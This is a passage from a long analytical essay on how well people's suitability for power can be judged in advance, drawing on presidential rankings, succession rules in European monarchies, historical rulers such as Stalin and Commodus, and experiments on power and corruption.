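Unfiltered presidents are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, and neither they nor filtered presidents are clearly better on average. If filtration made no difference, we would expect ten unfiltered presidents among the twenty at the extremes. A random ordering would put fifteen or more there only about once in 500 tries. So if the classification is sound, the pattern is hard to dismiss as luck, despite the small sample.

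The classification is the weakest part of the test. Whitford and Elkind describe the dividing line as eight years of national political experience in elective office, but Mukunda cannot have gone by years alone. Polk had spent fourteen years in the House of Representatives, four of them as Speaker, and Pierce had served nine years in Congress. Tyler, Fillmore and Andrew Johnson had each served at least eight, and all three were vice presidents who took over when a president died. The blog post *Why Most Leaders Are Replaceable (Even Thomas Jefferson)* (2013) gives this route to office as the reason Theodore Roosevelt counts as unfiltered.

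There is a good argument for counting vice presidents who succeeded dead presidents as unfiltered, because parties often chose them to please a region or faction without thinking of them as future presidents. Yet Harry Truman also came to office this way, and Mukunda uses him to illustrate filtration. Democratic leaders in 1944 expected Franklin Roosevelt to die in office, and they replaced Vice President Henry Wallace with Truman, a senator they knew and trusted. Polk and Pierce were surprise nominees of deadlocked conventions, which is presumably why they count as unfiltered. Each of these classifications is defensible, but whoever makes them already knows how the presidencies turned out.

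The result also depends heavily on the debatable classifications. If we classify Polk, Pierce, Tyler, Fillmore and Johnson by years in lower office and leave everyone else where Mukunda put him, ten of the fifteen unfiltered presidents are at the extremes. Randomly shuffling the list would put at least that many there about one time in ten. Reclassifying these five presidents therefore turns a striking result into one that few statisticians would accept. A better test would have people who know nothing about American history classify each career from a description that stops on inauguration day.

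Historians' rankings are also an odd measure of performance. The historian Arthur Schlesinger published the first known ranking in *Life* magazine in 1948, after asking scholars to sort presidents on a scale from "Failure" to "Great", according to Skeptic's *Ranking American Presidents*. Opinions of presidents also change over time. Polk, one of Mukunda's ten best, ranked 25th in a 2024 survey with just under 50 points out of 100, according to Indignity's *Rank presidents*. Grant, one of his ten worst, rose from 33rd in 2000 to 20th in 2021 in surveys by the television network C-SPAN. George W. Bush's standing has improved too, and the places of recent presidents depend on how C-SPAN combines its measures, according to Public Seminar (2026).

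Presidents' rankings depend on events as well as conduct. Lecture slides from UC Davis (2018) summarise the work of the psychologist Dean Simonton, who accounted for 83 percent of the variation in presidents' greatness ratings with six factors: years in office, years of war, assassination, scandal, being a war hero, and what he called intellectual brilliance. With only about forty presidents, six factors can fit the ratings closely partly by chance. Still, presidents do not control whether they are assassinated, and they often inherit wars. If voters turn to outsiders in a crisis, and a crisis gives any president the chance to become a hero or a failure, then unfiltered presidents would end up at the extremes of the rankings even if their characters were ordinary.

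The presidents since then are a small test of the theory. In 2012 Mukunda classed both Barack Obama and his challenger Mitt Romney as unfiltered, and told Fortune's *Do presidents need experience* (2012) that Romney would be an "extraordinarily high-variance choice". He later named Donald Trump, who had never worked in government before 2017, as the most unfiltered president ever, and Joe Biden, with 44 years in the Senate and vice presidency, as the most filtered. In C-SPAN's 2021 survey Obama ranked near the top and Trump near the bottom. The 2024 survey ranked Biden 14th while he was still in office. All three fit the theory, but half of all presidents are at one extreme or the other by definition, so coin tosses would get all three right one time in eight.

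James Buchanan is a harder case for the theory. He was among the most experienced people ever elected president, and many historians consider him the worst president because he let the country slide into civil war. Mukunda replies that the filter had gone wrong. A Democrat needed two-thirds of the convention's delegates to win the nomination, which gave the South a veto, and by the 1850s Southern leaders would accept only candidates who sided with slaveholders. Buchanan had satisfied them throughout his career and continued to do so as president.

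The explanation that the system was broken does not depend entirely on hindsight, because an observer in 1856 could have seen the two-thirds rule and what Southern delegates were demanding. Without such evidence, the same explanation could be used to excuse any failure of the theory. Evaluators pass the people who have what they are looking for, so a party looking for loyalty to one faction will get it. Nothing in the process requires evaluators to look for restraint in the use of power.

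Nixon had been a congressman, a senator and, for eight years, vice president, so his colleagues had watched him for a long time before he became president. They had seen that he was able, and many distrusted him, but they nominated him anyway. He then used the office to obstruct a criminal investigation into a burglary by his own campaign. If filtration worked as a test of honesty, it should have stopped him.

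### Barber's forecast for Nixon

James David Barber, a political scientist at Duke University, had warned about Nixon before the burglary. In *The Presidential Character* (1972) he sorted presidents by two questions. How much energy does the person put into political work, and does he seem to enjoy it? The answers give four types:

| | Enjoys the work | Does not enjoy it |
|---|---|---|
| **Puts in great energy** | Active-positive: Franklin Roosevelt, Truman, Kennedy | Active-negative: Wilson, Hoover, Lyndon Johnson, Nixon |
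| **Puts in less** | Passive-positive: Taft, Harding | Passive-negative: Coolidge, Eisenhower |

Barber worried most about active-negative presidents. He thought they worked compulsively to make up for low self-esteem, and so saw political opposition as a personal threat. He expected them to cling to a failing policy under pressure, as Wilson did over the League of Nations and Johnson over Vietnam. Barber looked for the pattern in a candidate's childhood and, above all, in his first independent political success, when the candidate found a way of operating that he would tend to repeat.

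Barber applied this to Nixon in 1969, Nixon's first year as president, and again in the book. He expected Nixon to be flexible on most policies but to dig in disastrously if he felt that his power and sense of virtue were under attack. Nixon then fought the Watergate investigators for two years and resigned. Barber did not predict the burglary, but he described the kind of situation that would bring out the danger and roughly what Nixon would do in it. Such a forecast about a person's disposition is much more useful than saying that the person is untrustworthy.

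Still, this is one successful forecast. When Barber designed the types, he already knew how the first ten of the book's eleven presidents had turned out. He later expected Jimmy Carter to be active-positive, the most promising type, but voters removed Carter after one term. Barber could rightly reply that a healthy character does not guarantee success, but that makes his favourable forecasts hard to refute.

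Scholars also disagreed about how to classify people. The political scientist Jeffrey Tulis argued in 1981 that Lincoln, who was melancholy and drove himself hard, was active-negative by Barber's own criteria. Barber called Eisenhower passive, as most observers in the 1950s did. Fred Greenstein then studied Eisenhower's papers for *The Hidden-Hand Presidency* (1982) and found that he had actively directed events while letting others take the public role. If a biographer can misjudge how active a president was even after two full terms, voters will have trouble judging how active a candidate would be.

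Later researchers tried to make such judgments more systematic. ScienceBlog describes a project by Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer in which more than 100 biographers, journalists and scholars rated 42 presidents on standard measures of personality. Standard measures make the ratings easier to compare. But the raters were experts who knew how each presidency had turned out, so they may have judged stubbornness more harshly in a failed president than in a successful one.

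### Judging Goldwater from a distance

Psychiatrists have tried to judge a candidate before the election, with results that embarrassed their profession. In 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, a senator from Arizona who spoke rather freely about using nuclear weapons. The magazine *Fact* wrote to all 12,356 psychiatrists on a medical mailing list and asked whether he was psychologically fit to be president. It received 2,417 replies:

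| Reply | Psychiatrists |
|---|---|
| Not fit | 1,189 |
| Fit | 657 |
| Did not know enough to say | 571 |

The magazine announced on its cover that 1,189 psychiatrists considered Goldwater unfit. That was just under half of those who replied and less than 10 percent of those it had asked. People with strong feelings about Goldwater had the most reason to reply, and respondents didn't need to have met him. Some diagnosed him with conditions such as paranoia, and others compared him to Hitler. Goldwater sued for libel and won $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages.

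The American Psychiatric Association's 1973 Goldwater rule makes it unethical for members to give a professional opinion on a public figure whom they have not examined and who has not consented. Critics of the rule say that a politician's decades of public conduct may reveal more than an hour in a consulting room, where the politician would be on guard. They have a point, since the nuclear reliability program also relies on people who see someone at work every day. But commanders in that program know the person and usually have no political quarrel with him, while the psychiatrists who wrote to *Fact* knew a candidate through his speeches and could vote in the election.

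Nobody can say whether the 1,189 psychiatrists who judged Barry Goldwater unfit to be president were wrong. He lost the 1964 election heavily, so, as with other rejected applicants, we don't know how he would have behaved in the job. *Fact* magazine did not ask the psychiatrists about the winner, Lyndon Johnson, who soon sent half a million troops to Vietnam.

### Soldiers, rebels and later wars

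Researchers can agree more easily on biographical facts, such as whether someone served in an army or joined a rebellion, than on character. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2014) collected such facts for more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004, and compared them with the military disputes and wars that each leader started. The leaders most likely to start a dispute or war had served in the military without seeing combat, or had once been rebels.

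Horowitz, Stam and Ellis extended the work in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015) and also found that leaders with military but no combat experience were among the most prone to conflict. A plausible explanation is that military training makes people comfortable with force, and that those who have been in combat also learn the harm it does. Former rebels took an enormous risk early in life, and it usually worked out for those who became heads of state.

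Other explanations are possible. Former rebels often govern new or unstable countries with hostile neighbours, so they might face more disputes whatever their temperament. Countries that expect to fight also train more soldiers, some of whom become leaders. But with 2,500 leaders, researchers can at least try to separate the effects of a leader's background from those of the country's circumstances, which they can hardly do with forty presidents.

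*What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) suggested that voters can learn something important from candidates' backgrounds. How much they can learn depends on the size of the effect and on how often leaders start disputes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary leader has a 10 percent chance of starting a dispute in any year, and that military service without combat raises this to 15 percent. Over a four-year term, the chance of starting at least one rises from 34 to 48 percent. A 50 percent increase in annual risk is a large effect by the standards of social science. But a voter who rejected every candidate with this background would still turn away slightly more people who would have started no disputes than people who would have started one.

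Carter and George W. Bush show how wide the category is. Both served without seeing combat, Carter in the Navy and Bush in the Air National Guard, but Bush invaded Iraq and Carter started no war. Anyone choosing between two candidates would learn more from what each had said and done about a particular conflict. The averages are more useful to people who deal with many leaders, such as a diplomat deciding which new governments to watch closely. The averages cover only readiness to use force, which is sometimes justified. A leader who avoids war may still rob or imprison citizens.

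### Good sellers, worse managers

None of these studies can measure precisely how well someone did in the lower role and then in the higher one, but companies that sell things can. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) uses records from 131 American firms to follow 38,843 sales workers, of whom 1,553 became managers between 2005 and 2011. The Peter Principle, from a 1969 satirical book, is the idea that employees rise until they reach a job they cannot do. The paper tests a more modest version, in which firms promote the workers who are best at their current jobs instead of those who would manage better.

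The researchers measured workers' performance by the dollar value of their sales. They judged managers by how the same salesperson's sales changed under different managers, to avoid giving managers credit for inheriting a strong team.

Someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15 percent more likely to be promoted to manager in a given month, the researchers write in a column for the World Economic Forum (2019). But among those promoted, each doubling of earlier sales went with a 7.5 percent fall in what the manager added to subordinates' sales. Within the same firm and month, a worker at the 75th percentile sold about eleven times as much as one at the 25th. If the pattern holds across that range, the stronger seller would add roughly a quarter less as a manager.

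Selection could produce this result even if selling skill were harmless or helpful. A firm that promotes a mediocre seller has probably noticed another strength, such as patience with trainees, while a star can win promotion without it. In an earlier draft, *Can Promotion Tournaments Produce Bad Managers?* (2016), Benson, Li and Shue explain that high sales could therefore look like a bad sign among managers even when they are a good sign among workers generally. The same distortion may affect any comparison of people who have reached high office, since a politician who got there without charm must have had some other strength.

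The researchers dealt with this by studying borderline promotions. In some months a firm promotes many people, so some workers get a post they would have narrowly missed in another month. Among these workers, the better sellers still made worse managers, which suggests that firms had lowered their standards for strong sellers. Benson and colleagues estimate that a firm that chose only for managerial ability could get managers who were 30 percent better by the study's measure.

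The firms may have known that promoting people for their sales could produce worse managers. The prospect of promotion makes everyone sell harder, and a rule based on sales figures protects a firm from accusations of favouritism. Firms whose managers ran large teams gave sales less weight, as we would expect if they understood the risk. Political parties have similar reasons to reward members who win elections and raise money, whether or not those members would govern well.

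The study concerns ability, which should be the easiest quality to judge in a lower role, and it covers only one promotion within the same firm. Even so, excellent sales predicted worse performance in the next job. Nobody has comparable figures for heads of state, so we cannot say whether winning elections is as poor a guide to governing. The study also did not measure honesty, which would be much harder for a firm to observe than sales.

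The firms' own records did contain a better sign of managerial ability. Workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but firms gave little weight to this when choosing whom to promote. One possible reason is that sales revenue is hard to fake, whereas workers who learned that shared credit led to promotion could add one another's names to their sales.

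## Succession: when candidates know what the judge wants to see

When a ruler chooses a successor, candidates can gain power only by pleasing the ruler, so they behave well in the ruler's presence whatever they are like. The ruler learns more about the successor only after handing over power, and usually cannot take it back by then. By contrast, a firm can demote a salesperson it wrongly promoted, and an agency can quickly withdraw a clearance.

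### Lear's question

Shakespeare's *King Lear* opens with an extreme case of candidates knowing what the judge wants to hear. Lear is over eighty and wants to retire. He plans to divide Britain among his three daughters, and he asks which of them loves him most so that he can be most generous to her. Goneril and Regan say their love has no limits. Cordelia, the youngest and his favourite, says she loves him as a daughter should, no more and no less. Lear disinherits her and splits her share between her sisters. He keeps the title of king and a hundred knights, and plans to stay with each sister in alternate months. The sisters soon bargain him down to fifty knights, then twenty-five, then none.

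Lear's question is a bad test because a greedy daughter could answer it at least as well as a loving one. He may not have meant it as a test, since two of his nobles already know the shares when the play begins, and he awards Goneril her land before Regan has spoken. The sisters also have a case for objecting to his hundred knights, because few people trying to govern would want that many of someone else's armed men in their house.

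Suppose instead that Goneril meant every word. She has loved her father all her life, but he has always been the king, able to reward her or cut her off. She has never had to host him as a demanding old man with no power over her, so she doesn't know how she would feel about him then. She would pass a perfect lie detector test and could still leave Lear out in the storm once he had given up his power.

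Lear might do better to hand over one castle first. Suppose he has ten of equal strength, gives one to Goneril, and lives there for a year. He would learn whether she can run a garrison and put up with his knights. If she threw him out, he could use the other nine castles to take it back. But a daughter who planned to get rid of him would be charming all year, because she would have nine more castles to gain. If he kept handing them over one at a time, she should stay charming until she had six and he could no longer defeat her. Her good record with five castles would be another case of perfect concealment, in which passing the tests does not change the odds that she is loyal.

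The slow handover works better if Goneril is sincere. She has no plan, so her temper may begin to show as she comes to need Lear less, perhaps when he gives her the third or fourth castle, while he can still stop the handover.

The trial works in another Shakespeare play, *Measure for Measure*. The Duke of Vienna gives his powers to Angelo, an official known for his strictness, and pretends to leave the city. He stays, disguised as a friar, and finds that Angelo has offered to spare a condemned man if the man's sister will sleep with him. Angelo reveals his character because he believes the duke has gone, and the duke can take his powers back. Real rulers can seldom convince a candidate that they aren't watching, or take back power once they have given it away.

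### Stalin, Nero and Commodus

A successor who turns out badly may have hidden what he was like. He may have behaved well sincerely, but only because somebody had power over him. Or he may have changed after taking power, for reasons that did not exist before. Each case needs a different remedy. Closer observation might expose someone who is hiding his character, but someone who behaves well only under restraint needs the restraint to continue after he takes office. If people change in office, others need a way to remove them.

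Joseph Stalin is a common example of concealment. He became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in April 1922 with Lenin's support, and the next month Lenin had the first of several strokes. In notes dictated that winter for a party congress, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered "unlimited authority" and might not always use it cautiously enough. He then added that Stalin was "too rude", a fault he considered tolerable among communists but not in a General Secretary, and suggested finding a way to replace him.

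In the notes, Lenin complains mostly that a familiar fault of Stalin's mattered more in a higher post. He had known Stalin since 1905 and had often found his harshness useful, so he does not seem to have just discovered a hidden side of him. He also foresaw nothing like the mass killings of the 1930s. But some of Stalin's rudeness was new. In December 1922 he abused Lenin's wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, over the telephone, which he would hardly have dared to do while Lenin was well. This suggests that his manners had depended on having a superior.

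Concealment is a better explanation of what followed. Delegates heard the notes in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death. Stalin offered to resign, but Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who feared Leon Trotsky more, helped him stay. For several years Stalin seemed one of the more moderate leaders. By the end of 1940, he had ordered the killing of the other five men Lenin had assessed in the notes, including Zinoviev and Kamenev. Nobody can show that he intended this in 1924. His offer to resign is consistent with either a schemer who expected a refusal or a loyal party man hurt by the criticism. The historian Stephen Kotkin, in *Stalin* (2014), also questions whether Lenin dictated the notes, though most historians accept that he did.

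Nero's early good conduct seems to have depended on his advisers' restraint of him. He became emperor in 54 CE, aged sixteen, under the guidance of his tutor Seneca and of Burrus, who commanded the palace guard. In a speech Seneca wrote, Nero promised to keep his household separate from the state and to respect the Senate's functions. Tacitus reports in the *Annals* that he largely kept his word at first. In 62, Burrus died and Seneca lost his influence. That year Nero divorced his wife Octavia, banished her and had her killed.

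But Tacitus also dates the poisoning of Britannicus, Nero's thirteen-year-old stepbrother and rival, to 55, only months into the good years. In 59 Nero had his mother killed. Seneca and Burrus evidently restrained the government more than they restrained Nero, and much of the good government was probably their work. If so, anyone who judged Nero by those years was crediting him with his supervisors' conduct. A judge could make the same mistake about any candidate who has had strong people around him.

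Marcus Aurelius spent longer preparing his son Commodus to rule than almost any other Roman emperor spent preparing an heir. He found him good teachers, gave him the title of Caesar at five, and made him co-emperor at fifteen. The two ruled together for nearly three years, about as close as Rome came to the trial with one castle. Commodus became sole emperor at eighteen, in 180. He left the government to favourites, executed senators and performed as a gladiator, until conspirators had him strangled on the last day of 192.

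Ancient writers disagree about what had gone wrong. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, thought Commodus was not wicked by nature but so simple and timid that his companions could control him. Herodian, a younger contemporary, writes that Commodus respected his father's advisers for a few years, but began treating senators as enemies after an assassin attacked him and claimed to be acting for the Senate. The *Historia Augusta*, a later and unreliable collection of imperial biographies, says that when Commodus was twelve, he ordered a bath attendant thrown into the furnace because the water was too cool. In Dio's account he was dependent on others, in Herodian's he changed, and in the *Historia Augusta* he had been cruel all along and had not hidden it.

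All three authors knew how the reign ended, and Dio had sat among the senators whom Commodus terrorised. Better records might settle some of it. A sudden turn after an assassination attempt suggests that the attempt changed him. Timing helps much less to distinguish someone who was pretending from a sincere subordinate, because both would start to behave differently when the restraint ended. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the candidate did earlier when he thought the judge would not hear of it, such as how he treated servants or what he wrote to friends.

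Marcus may have doubted his son, but he had little choice. The four emperors before him had adopted their successors, but none of them had a surviving son. If Marcus had adopted someone else, Commodus would have remained a rival whom any discontented general could support.

### Able ministers and impatient heirs

Rulers who fear rivals have a reason to avoid the most capable candidates. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained this in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In the model, a ruler's enemies may offer his vizier, or chief minister, a reward for betraying him. Only an able vizier can judge whether the enemies are strong enough to win.

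A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose three plots in ten would succeed with the vizier's help. Joining a successful plot is worth 3 to him, staying loyal is worth 1, and joining a failed plot is worth −4, because the ruler will punish him. The dull vizier cannot tell the plots apart, so he expects 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 4, or −1.9, from joining one, and he stays loyal. The able vizier can tell them apart, so he refuses the seven weak plots and joins the three strong ones, which are the plots where his loyalty would have saved the ruler.

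A ruler who expects this, and who fears plots more than bad administration, will appoint the dull vizier. He could promise the able one a larger reward for loyalty than his enemies can offer. But nobody can force him to keep that promise once the danger has passed, and he cannot keep it if he is overthrown.

The two viziers in this example want the same things and differ only in what they can see. Neither is loyal or disloyal by nature, so the ruler would gain nothing by examining their characters. Real ministers do have attachments and scruples, which the example leaves out. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the model's two authors, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin added repression. A ruler who represses his opponents is less likely to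 fall but has more to lose if he does, so he puts even more weight on loyalty. They offer this as an explanation of how disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward happen when better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop them.

An heir is more dangerous to a ruler than a minister is, because he gets the throne when the ruler dies. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) describes why a ruler is at risk whether or not he names an heir. If he names nobody, his supporters cannot count on a reward for their loyalty after his death, so they start preparing for the fight that will follow it and may strike first. If he names an heir, that person has a motive to remove him and gathers the power to do it. The political scientist John Herz called this dilemma the crown-prince problem in 1952.

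The economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1987 that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait. A brother of fifty who stands to succeed a king of fifty-two may never reign unless he removes him, whereas a son of twenty-five will probably outlive his father.

Sons do not always wait patiently for power. Henry II of England had his eldest surviving son crowned in 1170 but gave him almost nothing to govern. The son rebelled in 1173, after Henry tried to grant three castles to a younger son.

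### Kings by order of birth

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They sorted the states by whether the crown went to the eldest son, someone the elite elected (usually from the royal family), or the ruler's oldest brother. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies forced him out or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war.

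| | Eldest son | Election | Oldest brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age at accession | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

One study found that, after adjusting for changes over time, monarchs under primogeniture were about a quarter as likely to be deposed as elected monarchs. Monarchs whose brothers were next in line faced the highest risk, even though everyone knew who the heir was. This suggests that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one close to his own age.

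Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to impose primogeniture. To check this, the researchers also compared each state only with itself, relying on the twelve states that changed their rule. With controls for parliaments, religion and foreign threats, the risk was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison removes lasting differences between countries, but kings might still have changed the law when their position was already improving. The researchers also counted a new law only once a succession had followed it and the new monarch had lasted a year. This sensibly excludes laws that existed only on paper, but it also means that a law that failed at once does not count against the type of succession it introduced.

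They also found that monarchs succeeded by a brother were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by a son. This fits Tullock's argument, but people who overthrow a king rarely crown his son, so we would expect some difference even if no heir ever plotted.

Subjects also had reason to care, because successions often brought civil or foreign war, as OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) recounts. Opalo's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) quotes the abstract of a later study by Kokkonen and Sundell, which examined what happened after monarchs in 28 states died of natural causes. Because political unrest does not determine when such deaths occur, any rise in civil war after them probably comes from the succession itself. The study found a substantial rise, which hereditary rules reduced. The evidence that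 successions are dangerous is stronger than the evidence that primogeniture reduces the danger, because states did not get their succession rules by chance.

To the extent that primogeniture works, it does so because nobody vets the heir. An eldest son has no need to flatter his father, his younger brothers gain little by outshining him, and nobles know whom they will serve next. If anyone vetted the heir, his rivals would again have a reason to compete. Peter the Great did the opposite in 1722, when he gave the Russian tsar the right to name any successor. He died three years later without naming one, and Russia had a series of palace coups. Montesquieu, whom Kokkonen and Sundell quote, thought such arbitrary succession left the throne "tottering".

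Under strict primogeniture, Lear would not have divided his kingdom or asked his daughters how much they loved him. Goneril, the eldest, would have inherited all of Britain and Cordelia nothing, but Lear would have kept his knights until he died.

### The cost of taking whoever is born

Election and brother succession produced adults who were readier for battle, according to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, and states that gave this up seem to have been more vulnerable at first. Kokkonen and Sundell found that primogeniture initially raised the risk that foreign enemies would depose a monarch, and became an advantage only after two or three centuries. Of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout their existence, ten survived to 1800 and only one was conquered. All eleven that kept to the other rules lost their independence, nine of them to invaders.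 With so few states, geography or luck could account for much of the difference.

These figures measure how long kings and kingdoms lasted, not how well anyone governed. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies government more directly. It starts from the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1913 graded European monarchs for intellect and their states for political and economic performance. By his grades, succession by birth produced capable and incapable rulers about equally often. Of 339 reigns in 13 states, he put 123 under capable rulers, 128 under incapable ones, and 88 in between.

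Woods found that states did better under cleverer monarchs. But he graded both the monarchs and the states himself, and a historian may easily think a king clever because the kingdom prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding, which affected a ruler's ability but could be measured without relying on anyone's opinion of the reign. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children's minds. Carlos II of Spain, who did not talk until he was four, was the son of an uncle and niece, but earlier marriages between relatives made him slightly more inbred than the child of a brother and sister would be.

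Woods gave more inbred rulers lower grades for ability, even though he believed that marriage within successful dynasties produced better rulers. Their states also did worse on changes in territory and urban population, measures that don't depend on a historian's judgment. Using only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicts, the researchers estimate that a rise of a little less than one step on Woods's three-step scale increased a state's territory by 16 percent and its urban population by 14 percent over a reign. Capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles.

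A dynasty in trouble might have arranged marriages between cousins for political reasons, and the trouble rather than the inbreeding could then explain a bad reign a generation later. To address this, the researchers used only inbreeding from more distant generations, and the results barely changed. But they measured intellect, and Woods had tried to leave moral qualities out of his grades. A clever king who enlarged his territory may have been a disaster for the people he conquered, and the study does not show whether hereditary rulers abused their power more than chosen ones.

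An incapable king did much less damage where other people could stop him. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored how far parliaments and other bodies limited each monarch in the years before the reign began. The same rise in ability added about 14 percent to territory under monarchs with few limits, but made no detectable difference under those with substantial limits. This comparison is statistically weaker than their main result, because inbreeding predicts the combination of ability and limits less well. However, comparing inbreeding directly with territory and urban population shows the same pattern. Until 1600, a monarch's ability correlated with the state's performance about as closely in England as in France or Spain. The correlation disappeared after that, as parliament gained power over the crown.

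## Whether power changes people or reveals them

A parliament that can stop a bad king matters most when nobody can predict how a person will behave as king. Whether anyone can predict this depends partly on what power does to people. If power only brings out existing traits, an examiner could in principle find them beforehand, but if it makes people worse, even a perfect examination might soon be out of date.

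### Acton, Caro and a third possibility

The English historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He was arguing to Mandell Creighton, a historian of the papacy whom he thought too lenient towards popes, that historians should judge powerful people more severely than others. Corruption among the powerful would look much the same whether power damages its holder's character, as most readers take Acton to mean, attracts corrupt people, or lets ordinary people get away with more.

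Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, thinks power always reveals what a person is like, though it doesn't always corrupt. On his account, people seeking power have to hide whatever might put off their supporters, and they can stop hiding it once they have power. What power reveals may be good. Johnson opposed civil rights bills for most of his first twenty years in Congress, then pushed the Civil Rights Act through as president in 1964. Caro traces Johnson's sympathy for poor and non-white Americans back to 1928, when he taught Mexican American children in Texas.

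Another, less flattering explanation for Johnson's conduct is that his motives stayed the same while his incentives changed. Supporting civil rights would have lost him votes as a Texas congressman, but as a Democratic president in 1964 he had a national electorate to please.

A little arithmetic makes the three hypotheses easier to tell apart. Suppose an official could take a dollar more than people consider fair. Let *c* be the official's guilt about taking it and *s* the expected punishment, both measured in dollars. The official takes it if *c* + *s* is less than 1. (This adapts a formula for a leader's choices in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues.) Suppose also that *s* is 0.8 in a junior post with regular audits and 0.1 at the top.

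If power reveals people, *c* is fixed but differs from person to person. Someone with a *c* of 0.5 behaves well in the junior post and steals at the top, while someone with a *c* of 1.2 never steals. If power changes people, *c* falls, and an official who started at 1.2 may steal after a few years. If only the incentives matter, nearly everyone has a *c* of about 0.5, and so behaves well in the junior post and steals at the top.

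| | Power reveals | Power changes people | Only incentives change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who abuses a high office | Those already disposed to | Also people who would not have done so at first | Almost anyone |
| Effect of more years under the same conditions | Little | More abuse | Little |
| Conduct after returning to a junior post | As good as before | Possibly worse than before | As good as before |
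| Use of a perfect examination beforehand | Finds whom to reject | Describes only the starting point | Finds little difference between candidates |

All three could be partly true. To separate them, a researcher would ideally give people power at random, measure how much they differ under identical conditions, and follow them for years.

### Leaders in a money game

The best-known psychological theory of power predicts that power both changes people and reveals them. Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson argued in 2003 that people with power pay more attention to rewards and act more freely on impulse, because they have more resources and fewer people can punish them. People without power focus more on threats and on what others want. Powerful people see the world differently, but they also act more like themselves. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, suggests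 that a person's own traits may therefore determine whether power has good or bad effects.

Bendahan and colleagues tested what people do with real, if modest, power over money. In their first experiment they randomly made 162 of 478 Swiss business students leaders, and each leader divided money with either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. Leaders could keep the standard division, give up 10 points so that a follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points at a total cost to followers of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to take an extra 150 at a cost of 180. The share who took extra money rose with both kinds of power:

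| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose taking extra money, and the researchers told everyone the result. Then 168 students acted as leaders over fifteen rounds. All began with one follower, but after five rounds 72 of them, chosen at random, received two more followers, and after ten rounds they could also take the extra 150 points. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking extra money, 81 percent of those with added power took it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53 percent of those whose power stayed the same. This suggests many people will break a rule they have just endorsed even when they lead only one person.

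Several weeks earlier, the students had completed a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Leaders who scored as honest took less at the start, but the researchers found no sign that extra power affected them less than it affected other leaders. They concluded that honesty does not shield leaders from corruption. As far as a sample of 168 leaders can show, they are right that honesty did not limit how much more leaders took as they gained power. But if honest leaders started by taking less and increased by a similar amount, they would still tend to take less in the end, so someone choosing a leader would have reason to prefer them.

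The researchers measured testosterone in saliva and found that the effect of power was more than twice as large among leaders with high levels as among those with low levels. This suggests that power affects people differently depending on a fairly stable trait, though other teams would have to repeat the result before anyone considered using it in vetting.

Whether power altered anybody's motives is less clear, because the temptation also changed. A leader with one follower had to take 60 points from one person, while a leader with three took only 20 from each. As Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge, someone with an unchanged conscience might refuse the first and accept the second. The extra option then tripled what a leader could gain. The experiments therefore fit the incentive hypothesis at least as well as Acton's. Leaders whose power stayed the same took extra money about as often at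 the end as at the beginning, so repeated temptation alone did not weaken their restraint, at least over fifteen rounds.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found results closer to Caro's view. They surveyed working adults and ran an experiment with a commons dilemma, in which people can enrich themselves by drawing on a shared resource. They also measured moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one.

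If that is right, vetters should look for moral identity. But Bendahan and colleagues knew of this result and predicted that honesty would protect leaders in the same way, and it didn't. The two teams measured different traits. Bendahan's team also gave people followers and money, while the other team studied people's sense of their own power. A useful next experiment would measure both traits and then give people real power.

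Two other experiments offer better evidence of change. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) also varied how many followers and options leaders had, and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way. Incentives are a harder explanation to support here because leaders don't gain money by reasoning badly, although they may have been looking for excuses to take more.

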